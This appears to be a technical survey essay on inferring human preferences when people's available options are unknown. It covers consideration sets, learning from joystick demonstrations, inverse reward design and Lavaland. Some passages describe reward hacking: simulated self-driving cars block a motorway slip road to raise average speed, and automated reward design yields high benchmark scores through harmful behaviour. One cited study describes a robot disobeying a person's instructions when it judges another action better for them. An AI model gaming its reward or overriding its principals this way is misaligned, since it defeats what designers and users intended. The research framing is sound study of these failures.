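Even a complete record of purchases at every combination of price and income may not show whether people dislike a product or overlook it. In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) let each consumer have any tastes and consider any fixed set of products. They prove that for every such population there is another in which everyone considers every product and buys exactly the same things, so purchase data of this kind cannot distinguish between the two. They construct the second population by replacing each consumer's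 failure to notice a product with a dislike strong enough that the consumer never buys it.

Some rival methods look for signs of inattention in how buyers respond to prices. Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl compare how the price of one product affects demand for a second with how the second's price affects demand for the first. In their model, the two effects are equal if every buyer considers every product. Bhattacharya and Martin give an example in which this condition holds but the effects still differ, because buyers value leftover money more when they have one product than when they have the other. They also show that the effects can be equal even when buyers overlook some products.

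Low sales of a new fuel-efficient car may mean that buyers don't care about fuel efficiency or that they haven't heard of the car. Either way, the same calculation gives the amount of money that would compensate each buyer for a tax on cars, provided the tax doesn't change which cars people consider. The ambiguity does matter for a value learner, because it may choose a car on someone's behalf. If it buys the fuel-efficient model for someone who had never heard of it, the person may be delighted or may be stuck with a car they dislike, and the two explanations for low sales lead to opposite predictions.

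Bhattacharya and Martin also identify a case where behaviour would show whether people had considered an option. If a subsidy is so large that almost anyone who considers the product will take it, the people who still don't take it must not be considering it. A designer could similarly offer the person a large reward for doing *x*. But the offer would presumably draw their attention to *x*, so their response would reveal more about the value of *x* than about whether they had noticed it before.

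### A little doubt about availability

A learner doesn't have to decide whether *x* was available. It can assign a probability to each possibility and average over them. Suppose *x* was available on all 20 occasions with probability $q$, and otherwise on none. If it was never available, the 20 choices are equally likely whatever its reward $v$, so their relative likelihood becomes

$$q\left(\frac{2}{2+e^{v}}\right)^{20} + (1-q)$$

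| Reward of *x* ($v$) | Certainly available ($q = 1$) | $q = 0.99$ | $q = 0.9$ | $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 in 100 trillion | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| −3 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| −5 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

With $q = 0.9$, the likelihood of a reward of 2 is about 15% of the likelihood of a reward of −3. With only a 1% doubt that *x* was available, the ratio is about 1.6%, and with no doubt it is almost zero. A small doubt about availability is therefore enough to prevent high values from being ruled out.

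More observations of the same kind don't remove the doubt, because the likelihood of a high reward never drops below $1-q$. After 200 choices without *x*, and with $q = 0.9$, a reward of 2 still has a likelihood of 0.10, while the likelihood of a reward of −3 has fallen to 0.11. Someone who mildly disliked *x* would probably have chosen it at least once in 200 tries, so the long record is almost as strong evidence against mild dislike as it is against liking.

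The learner should also update its belief about whether *x* was available. If its prior for $v$ is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then 20 choices without *x* lower the probability that *x* was available from 90% to about 19%. Its average estimate of $v$ is then −0.3, compared with −1.8 if it had been certain that *x* was available. With a standard deviation of 3, the probability of availability falls only to 63%, because the wider prior gives more probability to rewards low enough to explain why *x* was never chosen. Like the strength of the dislike, the probability of availability depends heavily on a number that the designers picked in advance, in this case the prior's standard deviation.

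It also matters whether the doubt is about all 20 occasions together or about each one separately. Suppose the person notices *x* with probability $g$ each time, independently, as in the model of Manzini and Mariotti. The likelihood is then

$$\left(g\,\frac{2}{2+e^{v}} + 1 - g\right)^{20}$$

With $g = 0.9$ and $v = 2$, this comes to about 2 in 100 billion. A person who overlooks *x* one evening in ten still sees it on most evenings, and someone who liked it that much would have taken it. The high value remains plausible only when $g$ is very low. At $g = 0.05$, the likelihood is 0.45. A lasting obstacle, such as missing equipment or an idea that has never occurred to the person, could therefore explain why someone never chose a highly valued *x*, but occasional lapses of attention do very little to explain it.

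The probability of availability, $q$, should therefore differ from one option to the next. If designers set it at 0.9 for everything, the learner gives a way of clearing the table that smashes the crockery the same 10% chance of having been unavailable or unnoticed as one that saves an hour a week. But people know that they can drop a plate, and they could do it any evening, so $q$ for that option should be very close to 1.

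### Learning what people believe and attend to

People may also avoid an option because they are wrong about what it would do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that a person acts almost optimally for the world as they imagine it. Its method watches the person do tasks with known goals and estimates what they must believe about the effects of their actions for their behaviour to make sense. It then uses those beliefs to interpret their behaviour on tasks with unknown goals. In a simulated grid, a standard learner that assumed people knew how their actions worked failed to recover their rewards. The same learner recovered the rewards accurately when it was given the estimated beliefs.

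Reddy and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and a slowed-down version of the game's physics best explained their moves. For each command, the software then worked out where the player expected the craft to go and took whatever action would send it there under the game's real physics. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

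This method depends on knowing the person's goals in several practice tasks. With only one task, a belief that every action leads straight to the target would fully explain the behaviour. Another method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Prohibitions raise the same difficulty, because a learner can infer them from behaviour only if it already knows what people want.

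False beliefs are less of a problem when a learner's model includes them. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two simulated people share a goal, but only one believes that the robot can move through walls. Each compares short stretches of robot behaviour by their reward plus how well they expect things to go afterwards. A learner that models this expectation separately from the reward can recover a reward function that matches what people want, even from someone with false beliefs.

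Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that people failed to attend to. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup across a table may concentrate on keeping it upright and avoiding collisions, and pass a laptop at a different distance each time. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have had too much else to think about. Merker and colleagues write the probability of a path $\tau$ as

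$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about feature $\phi_i$ and $\beta_i$ is how reliably they attend to it. If either is zero, the feature has no effect on behaviour, and the demonstrations can't show which one it was.

Their method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, and compares this with how much it varies when simulated robots pursue or ignore the feature. If the feature varies about as much as it does when ignored, the method flags it, and the robot asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's rewards better than asking about features at random.

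A never-chosen option is a harder case for this method. No plates are broken in any demonstration, so the number of broken plates doesn't vary. This lack of variation would indicate care only if the simulated robots that ignore plates break some. If those robots rarely come near a plate, careful and careless demonstrators look the same, much as they did when the vase stood far from Alice's route.

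In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without assuming a fixed model of human choice. The training examples pair behaviour with the known rewards behind it. On simulated robot tasks, the system inferred rewards from even arbitrarily poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. Designers don't have to specify a choice set, but they need examples with known rewards that resemble the behaviour the system will later see. To learn that people sometimes miss a good option, the system would need examples of people who are known to want something like *x* but never take it.

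### The case for assuming more options

Since these methods leave much of the choice set to guesswork, designers need to know which wrong guesses do the least damage. Freedman and colleagues sort the possible mistakes into five classes, based on whether the assumed choice set leaves out options the person had, includes options the person lacked, or both, and on whether the person could have chosen the best option across both sets. They exclude cases where that best option is missing from the assumed set, since the person would choose it and the robot would notice its mistake.

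| Class | Mistake in the assumed choice set | Could the person take the best option? | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few options | Yes | Too confident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many options | Yes | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some extra | Yes | Too confident | About 0 |
| B2 | Too many options | No | Not confident enough | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some missing, some extra | No | Varies | 2.06 |

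The figures come from four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, containing varying amounts of lava. A robot starts in the top-left corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom-right. The robot is given the value the person places on the goal, but has to infer the values they place on lava and on each extra step. Freedman and colleagues collected every path that would be best under at least one candidate reward function, then drew pairs of choice sets from this collection at random, six per grid for each class, or 24 per class. A simulated person picked the best path in their own set, and the robot interpreted that choice using the assumed set.

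Regret is the reward the robot would have earned had it known the person's choice set, minus the reward it earned with the wrong one. It can be negative, because a mistaken assumption sometimes leads the robot closer to the truth by luck. The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake usually made no difference to how well the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the highest being 24.7.

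A robot can infer the opposite of what a person wants when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes they had. In one example, the person can take only two paths, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other path and assumes that the person could have taken several shorter routes with less lava, so it concludes that they like long walks through lava. If the assumed set included everything the person could do, it would also contain the path they turned down, which had more lava, and the robot could at least tell that they dislike lava.

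Freedman and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions these mistakes cost nothing on average. The person must make the same choice from either set, and the sets must come from a symmetric distribution, so that any pair is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped. Let $R(C, c)$ be the reward the robot earns after interpreting the choice $c$ with the set $C$. If the person's set is $C_x$ and the robot assumes $C_y$, the regret is

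$$R(C_x, c) - R(C_y, c)$$

Swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret, which is why the first two rows of the table mirror each other. Both versions are equally likely, so the expected regret is zero. The symmetry condition is unlikely to hold for a designer who starts from a list of everything physically possible, because that designer will nearly always assume too many options rather than too few.

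They advise designers to err towards assuming that the person has many options. This makes the worst class less likely. The robot is then more likely to assume too many options while the best one is still available to the person, and in that case mean regret was slightly negative.

One of their own tests shows the risk in this advice. In a fifth grid, the simulated person takes "goal" to mean the end of the journey, and so considers only paths that finish there. The best path avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The robot's assumed set of options is too large by this one path, so the robot treats the path as one the person considered and rejected. It then learns a badly wrong reward function from the person's long route through some lava, with a regret of 0.67.

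### The case for assuming fewer options

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) give the opposite advice in *I Know What You Meant*. They consider people who control an assistive robot arm with a joystick, perhaps because of a disability. Someone wants to teach the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but the controls are so difficult that even their best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes they could have made any movement infers that they want to spill the coffee, because most of the alternatives would have spilled less.

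In their proofs, Jonnavittula and Losey assume that people always choose the best option they have. Each candidate reward function is then either consistent with a demonstration or ruled out by it, and every extra option the robot assumes the person had can only rule out more candidates. A robot that assumes too many options therefore ends up at least as confident as it should be, and usually more. At worst, it becomes certain of the wrong reward function because it ruled out the right one based on an option the person didn't have. A robot that assumes too few options ends up with too little confidence. At worst, it assumes the demonstration was the only option, so it can't rule out any candidate and learns nothing.

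The robot also can't wait for people to show everything they can do, because people demonstrate what they want, not the limits of their skill. Suppose someone can either tilt a cup or flip it over, and flipping is worse by one unit of reward. With $\beta = 5$, the chance that they flip the cup even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%, so flipping would probably never appear in the record even though it was always available.

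Their algorithm therefore builds a small choice set for each person:

1. Start with the person's own demonstrations.
2. Add versions with small random deviations, as if the person had nudged the joystick by mistake.
3. Add versions that need fewer commands.
4. Add versions in which the commands change less often.
5. Apply the usual formula for a noisily rational chooser to this set alone.

For the third step, the algorithm looks for the sequence of commands that solves

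$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \|U\|_1^2$$

Here $\xi$ is the demonstrated movement, $g(U)$ is the movement that the commands $U$ would produce, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the algorithm favours less input over a close match. Most of these alternatives spill more coffee than the person did. Compared with them, the demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright, so the robot learns to carry it upright even though nobody has demonstrated that.

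Jonnavittula and Losey tested this on simulated people of limited ability in four settings. In one, the person could see only a short distance ahead while steering around lava. In two others, the person could change commands only so often while balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. In the fourth, the person had to guide three cars through an obstacle course while controlling one at a time. The algorithm used their poor demonstrations to recover what they wanted. As the proofs predicted, a robot that assumed people could do anything was more confident than one given their real choice set, and robots that underestimated what people could do were less confident.

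Ten students at Virginia Tech then taught a real robot arm three tasks, with three to five demonstrations of each. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly. The students had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the arm, stack a marker while the arm moved erratically, and carry coffee with controls that tilted the cup whenever the arm moved across the table. The standard method learned to copy the flawed demonstrations. The new method estimated the intended rewards more accurately and produced nearly ideal movements. It also did better than a version that used only random deviations, so the simpler alternatives helped. The students rated the new method significantly higher than the other two.

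The study is small, and its tasks suit the method because the researchers knew that the students couldn't do what they wanted. The algorithm in effect assumes that people demonstrate the best they can do. If a skilled user deliberately tipped a little coffee into a saucer, the record would be of the same kind, with clumsier alternatives that spill more, and the robot might conclude that the user had been trying not to spill any.

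### Why the advice conflicts

The two papers disagree about confidence as well as what to do. According to Freedman and colleagues, a robot that assumes too many options is typically underconfident, but Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it becomes overconfident. Neither paper resolves the conflict. The explanation below comes from comparing their assumptions, and no experiment has tested it.

Part of the answer is that the robot interprets the simulated people in the lava grids as noisy choosers, although they choose perfectly. For a noisy chooser, an extra option can cancel out evidence. Suppose a person carries coffee by a clear route, and the robot wants to know whether they care about the laptop or the rug. Carrying it over the object they care about reduces their reward by 3 units, and carrying it over the other reduces it by 0.1. If the robot starts from even odds, with $\beta = 1$,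 and thinks the only alternative was a route over the laptop, it becomes 64% confident that they care about the laptop. If it adds a route over the rug, its confidence returns to 50%. If it assumed a perfect chooser, it would stay at 50% throughout, because the clear route is best whichever object the person cares about. Extra options could then only rule out possible preferences, so they would never reduce confidence.

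The papers also differ in whether people could do what they wanted. When the best option is within reach, any extra options the robot assumes the person had are worse by the person's true reward function. If the person chooses perfectly, these options can rule out false reward functions but never the true one. Jonnavittula and Losey would call the resulting robot overconfident because it is surer than its evidence warrants, but its extra confidence is in the true reward function. When the best option is out of reach, the extra options include something better than what the person did, which counts against the true reward function. The best option is out of reach in every case in the joystick study, but the theorem about zero expected regret leaves out many such cases because it requires the person to make the same choice with or without the extra options.

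The lava grid results give some support to the advice to assume fewer options. Mean regret was 0.04 when the assumed set contained only things the person could do, and 0.23 when it contained all of those things plus a better option that was out of reach. With 24 cases in each class and a lot of scatter, the difference could easily be chance.

Finally, the two teams mean different things by a small set. A small set drawn at random may keep the options that are better than what the person did and drop those that are worse, which is how a robot comes to infer the opposite of the truth. Jonnavittula and Losey build theirs from degraded versions of the demonstration, so it should nearly always contain something worse. Adding every option the person could have taken also ensures this, as long as at least one of them was worse. Both pieces of advice may work largely because they give the robot a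 worse option to compare with the person's choice.

For a particular option such as *x*, this makes whether the person could have chosen it more important than the size of the assumed set. Anyone clearing a table could drop a plate, so a learner that leaves plate-dropping out of the set loses good evidence that people don't want to drop plates. Most people can't carry a full cup level with a bad joystick, so a learner that includes that option will wrongly infer that they like spilling. A learner that leaves it out can still work out how good a level cup would be from how hard people try to avoid spilling, because a level cup has the same features as a tilted one.

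## Treating the option as unknown and avoiding it: inverse reward design

If a learner can't tell whether people rejected an option or never had it, it can treat the option's value as unknown and avoid it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a robot could do this when a designer has written its reward function. The paper treats writing a reward function as human behaviour like any other, so the robot should take the written function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it.

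In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function, the proxy reward, that favours quick routes and penalises driving on grass. The true reward, which exists only in her head, would also penalise driving into lava, but she didn't consider lava when writing the proxy. If the robot encounters lava and treats the proxy as the true reward, it may drive straight in.

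Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret each other's remarks. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Just as the listener has to consider what else the speaker could have said, the robot has to consider which other reward functions Alice could have written and how it would have behaved under each.

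### From the written reward to the intended one

The method has four steps:

1. Take the training environment $\tilde M$, which is the setting the designer had in view when writing the proxy.
2. Work out how a robot that followed the proxy weights $\tilde w$ would behave there, and record the average total of each feature, such as steps taken and squares of grass crossed. Call this list of totals $\tilde\phi$.
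3. Assume that the designer is more likely to write a proxy the better this behaviour scores on the true weights $w$.
4. Use Bayes' rule to turn this assumption into a probability distribution over the true weights.

The third step is the formula for a noisily rational chooser again, except that the options are now reward functions the designer could have written:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}$$

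Here $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every possible proxy, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The fourth step gives the posterior, which is the robot's belief about the true weights after it has seen the proxy:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The numbers in the proxy affect this belief only through the behaviour they produce in training, so the robot draws the same conclusions from any two proxies that would make it behave identically there.

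Calculating $\tilde Z(w)$ is usually impractical, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward function the designer might have written. One workaround is to add up a random sample of them. The other is to replace $\tilde Z(w)$ with

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w\cdot\phi(\xi))\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

which covers every course of action $\xi$ in the training environment instead of every proxy. The robot then treats its own behaviour under the proxy as a batch of $\beta$ demonstrations by an expert, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to them. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it counts.

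With this approximation, the training environment has the role that the assumed choice set had for demonstrations. Any course of action possible in that environment counts as something the designer could have had the robot do, and anything absent from the environment has no effect on the robot's beliefs.

### A short path across lava

Suppose the training environment has no lava, and the proxy gives lava a weight of 0 because the designer never thought about it. The true weight could be −10, 0 or +10, each with a prior probability of one-third. The designer could have written any of these numbers in the proxy, and all three would have led to the same behaviour in training. The chance that the designer would write 0 is therefore the same for each possible true weight, so each keeps its probability of one-third.

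The robot then starts working somewhere new. It can take a two-step path that crosses one square of lava or a six-step detour that avoids it. Each step reduces its reward by 1.

| Weight on lava | Short path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| +10 | 8 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | −12 | −6 |

A robot that maximises its average reward crosses the lava. The three weights average to 0, so it behaves as if it were certain that lava is harmless. A robot that uses worst-case planning, choosing the path that does best under the least favourable weight, takes the detour. The posterior makes both robots equally unsure about lava, so the second robot avoids it only because of worst-case planning.

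If the square contains gold instead of lava, every number in the table stays the same, and the worst-case planner still takes the detour. The detour earns 6 more units of reward than crossing the square if the square is worth -10, and 14 fewer if it is worth 10.

Whether the robot takes the detour also depends on how bad the designers' prior allows an unfamiliar square to be. If the most negative weight in the prior were −3, the worst case for the short path would be −5, and the robot would take that path.

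### What the designer had in view

Lava stays unknown in this example because the training environment had none. If that environment had contained lava and the proxy had still given it a weight of 0, the robot would reach a different conclusion, which would depend on where the lava was. The figures below use the exact formula with $\beta = 1$, for a robot that always takes the best route under its proxy. In the cases with lava, there are again two routes, of two and six steps, and one crosses a lava square.

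| Lava in the training environment | Chance of −10 | Chance of 0 | Chance of +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| On the two-step route | 0.2% | 50% | 50% |
| On the six-step route | 50% | 50% | 0.2% |

When the lava is on the short route, following the proxy reward takes the robot through it. A designer who hated lava would almost certainly have written a different reward, so the robot concludes that lava is harmless at worst. When the lava is on the long route, following the proxy keeps the robot away from it. The robot then concludes that the designer can't have wanted it to cross lava, and avoids lava even if it plans for the average case.

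Both conclusions are reasonable if the designer knew about the lava, but not if she overlooked it. The robot therefore needs to know which possibilities the designer considered, and it can't learn that from a list of everything the environment contained. Suppose a designer uses the household simulator to write a reward function for clearing the table quickly, and forgets that the simulator lets robots break plates. If smashing the plates is the quickest way to clear the table, a robot that assumes she considered every available action will conclude that she doesn't mind. When a robot learns from demonstrations, assuming too many options can cause the opposite error, making it think people dislike things they merely couldn't do.

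In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that a proxy doesn't come "out of the blue", and that the environment it was written for helps the robot interpret it. The example was a company that builds a warehouse full of mock living rooms and has roboticists adjust the reward function until its robot tidies them well. The company would then know exactly what the training environment contained, but would be less sure what the roboticists had noticed. If the robot scratched the floor on every run and nobody noticed, the method would treat the scratches as acceptable.

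Some models leave out this link between the proxy and its setting. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the proxy as independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed, so knowing where a designer worked would not help a robot interpret the proxy she wrote.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with four kinds of terrain: dirt, grass, lava and the target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured how often robots entered a lava square, comparing those that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning with those that took the proxy literally.

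In the two simpler versions, the robot's sensors identified the terrain directly, and the researchers picked the proxy at random. One version tested for side effects, with lava as a separate feature that had never appeared in training. The other tested for reward hacking, in which a robot earns a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. Here the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The designer could have meant the robot to rely on either sensor, so the worst-case planner headed for squares that both identified as the target.

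The two harder versions had no sensor for lava. The robot observed 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The designer wanted to give the target a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. In the raw-observation version, a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains turned the 50 numbers into a reward. In the classifier version, a program first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigned a reward to each label.

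The robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal ones in both simple versions. The results were similar in the raw-observation version, where nobody had given the robots a concept of lava. Reward functions that penalised lava's unusual readings fitted the training behaviour as well as the designer's own, so the worst case for a lava square was bad.

The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had to label each lava square as dirt, grass or target, and there was a good chance it would label at least one as a target. Inverse reward design also had less information, because it reasoned about terrain that the classifier had already labelled. This is a problem for using the method on never-chosen options, because a robot can't be cautious about a new option that its own perception has labelled as a familiar one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues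 present all these comparisons as bar charts without printed percentages.

The experiments support the claim that the method avoids unfamiliar hazards, but they don't measure what an agent loses by avoiding unfamiliar terrain that is safe. Lava was the only new terrain, so avoiding anything new was always correct. The proxies were also random or fixed in advance, and no human designer wrote one.

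### Worst case for the path or for each step

Worst-case planning comes in two forms. In both, the robot draws a set of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior. It can then judge each path by the one set of weights that is least favourable to the path as a whole:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

Or it can pick the least favourable weights separately at every step $s_t$ along the way:

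$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

Suppose a path crosses one red square and one blue square, and the robot has drawn two sets of weights. One set gives red −10 and blue +10, and the other does the reverse. The whole path scores 0 under both sets. If the robot instead takes the worst score for each square separately, the path scores −20, even though neither set makes both squares bad.

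The step-by-step form is more conservative, and it was substantially more robust in preliminary tests in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because a limited sample only roughly represents the posterior. The whole-path form protects the robot from several unfamiliar terrains at once only if a single sampled set of weights gives all of them bad ratings. If each of four terrains gets a rating of −10 in a third of the samples, independently of the other terrains, only about one sample in 81 gives all four that rating. The step-by-step form needs just one bad rating for each terrain, and these can come from different samples.

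Sampling also makes the worst case depend on how many weights the robot draws. When lava lay on the two-step training route, each sampled weight had about a 0.2% chance of being −10. A robot that draws 100 samples has a 22% chance of getting at least one such weight, and one that draws 1,000 has a 92% chance. A robot with more computing power to draw samples would therefore be more cautious on the same evidence.

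### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Rewards have no natural zero. Adding 5 to the value of every path under one reward function doesn't change which path is best under that function, or which path a robot that maximises average reward would choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the features by a constant doesn't change their posterior. But a worst-case planner compares values from different reward functions, so its choice can depend on where each function's zero is set.

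In the lava example, if rewards are measured relative to the short path, that path scores 0 whatever the weight on lava. The detour scores +6 if the weight is −10, −4 if it is 0, and −14 if it is +10. Its worst case is now −14, so the same planner with the same beliefs crosses the lava. In general, if the designers set one option's features to zero, a worst-case planner will choose it unless another option is better under every reward function in the sample.

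Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- The starting state counts as zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about everything else.
- The average features of the robot's behaviour in training count as zero, so the robot tends to stick to what it would have done there.
- Each reward function has its own zero, the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated rewards over all available paths. A path then scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every reward function.

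Applied to the lava example, they lead to different choices. For the second, suppose that the training trip took two steps.

| Reference point | Short path, worst case | Detour, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −12 | −6 | Detour |
| Behaviour in training | −10 | −4 | Detour |
| All available paths | −6 | −14 | Short path |

With the last reference point, a path's score is roughly how far it falls short of the best path available. Missing a square worth 10 is then a bigger loss than stepping on one worth −10, because the detour's extra steps add to the first loss and reduce the second. So worst-case planning avoids the unfamiliar here only if the reference point is something familiar, such as staying put or doing what the robot did in training.

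In Lavaland, using behaviour in training as the reference point worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best reference point to vary by situation.

### The pot of gold and other limits

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. They expect telling the two apart to require follow-up questions to the designer, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops a way to choose such questions.

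Some cautious planners do worse with gold than a worst-case planner does. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the method to robots that keep meeting new features after deployment. It tests two planners. One uses the lowest sampled reward for each square. The other takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance, a measure of how much the sampled rewards differ. Suppose a square is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Its average is 5 and its variance is 25, so with a multiple of 1 it scores −20. The robot would walk up to 19 extra steps to avoid this harmless square. A worst-case planner measuring from the starting state would score the square 0 and walk across it. Liampas reports "blindness to success" as a problem with these simple planners.

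Inverse reward design also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, or close to one. If a robot in Lavaland saw each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weights on those colors would match what Alice wants. The robot would then spread its belief over reward functions that were all wrong, and even the lowest reward they gave to terrain it should avoid might not be low enough to keep it away.

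Missing features cause a similar problem in related work that Hadfield-Menell described to AXRP. A simulated person repeatedly told a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot could disobey if it judged another action to be better for the person. When the researchers hid features that mattered to the person, the robot could become "confidently wrong", sometimes disobeying in the very first round. When they added features that didn't matter, the robot eventually learned to ignore them. For a never-chosen option, this suggests that designers should give the robot more features than they think it needs, because it can only be unsure about differences it can represent.

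The model of the designer is simple too. It allows only for random mistakes, but real designers probably make systematic ones, such as rewarding whatever is easy to measure. A robot that expects only random mistakes will treat a systematic one as evidence of what the designer wants, especially if it assumes she has a high $\beta$.

### What researchers have built on it

Several later methods keep the inference but not the cautious planning. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them. It treats the proxies as independent evidence about the true reward and combines them into one posterior. But the robot plans with the average reward function under that posterior, so by the same calculation as in the lava example, it would cross any terrain that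 was missing from every training environment, unless its prior already penalized that terrain.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) do something similar for language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from the original model, and infer a distribution over the reward functions that could explain the difference. Each reward function is again a weighted sum of features. When the plausible reward functions disagree about an answer, the method flags the prompt as one where an auditor shouldn't trust the inferred objective. The same kind of doubt kept the robot out of the lava, but here the method uses it to warn a person. To train a model, Bou and colleagues use the average reward over the distribution. This reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward, which was a toxicity classifier.

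A user's prompt to a language model can also be seen as a proxy reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes it as an incomplete version of what the user wants, where the missing parts include "the alternatives that were rejected without record". An assistant that applied inverse reward design to a prompt would have to work out what situation the user had in mind when writing it. If a user asked the assistant to tidy up a folder, believing it held only drafts, the request would be weak evidence about what to do with a signed contract found there.

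Other recent work covers proxies that fail even in the setting they were written for. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out that inverse reward design assumes the written reward produces nearly optimal behaviour, which isn't true in their tests. In one test, a designer who wants good traffic flow rewards a high average speed, and the self-driving cars learn to block a motorway's slip road so that no other vehicles can join. A robot using inverse reward design would take the blocked slip road as evidence that the designer was happy with it, just as it did with lava on the two-step route.

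Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' alternative keeps the proxy reward and learns a correction to add to it. A person compares the resulting behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. If the person prefers the reference behaviour, the method mainly lowers the reward for what the proxy encouraged instead of raising the reward for the reference behaviour. In four simulated settings, covering traffic, lockdown rules, insulin doses and watering tomatoes, this matched or beat every other method they tried within the allowed number of comparisons. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, and the work does not address language models.

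Such failures may become harder to spot as language models take over writing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods for automating this task, which are unrelated to inverse reward design despite the similar name. In a study with two people, it found that the resulting rewards could produce high benchmark scores through unnatural or even harmful behaviour. A robot that took those scores as proof of good behaviour in training would be relying on a false assumption.

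Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also link doubt to caution, but their learner works from demonstrations instead of a written reward. Their method keeps a distribution over reward functions even when the learner sees only the raw pixels of a video game. In a small example grid, the learner knows the reward of every square except one, and a single demonstration leaves open whether that square is worth crossing. On average, crossing it is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2, so a learner that plans for the average crosses. When the learner subtracts two standard deviations from its estimates, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and the learner goes round.

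Bajgar and colleagues also measured how this caution affected performance on 100 random grids of 64 squares, where the demonstrations covered at most 25 squares. They scored behaviour from 0 for moving at random to 100 for the best possible. Planning for the worst tenth of plausible reward functions, instead of the average, lowered the true score from 70.8 to 66.9 and raised the score in that worst tenth only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error. When they used a slower, more exact method to calculate the distribution over reward functions, the worst-tenth score rose from 59.9 to 62.1 and the true score hardly changed. The behaviour with the best true score had a worst-tenth score of −4, because it did not avoid squares that the expert had never visited.

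## Other cautious methods and what they give up

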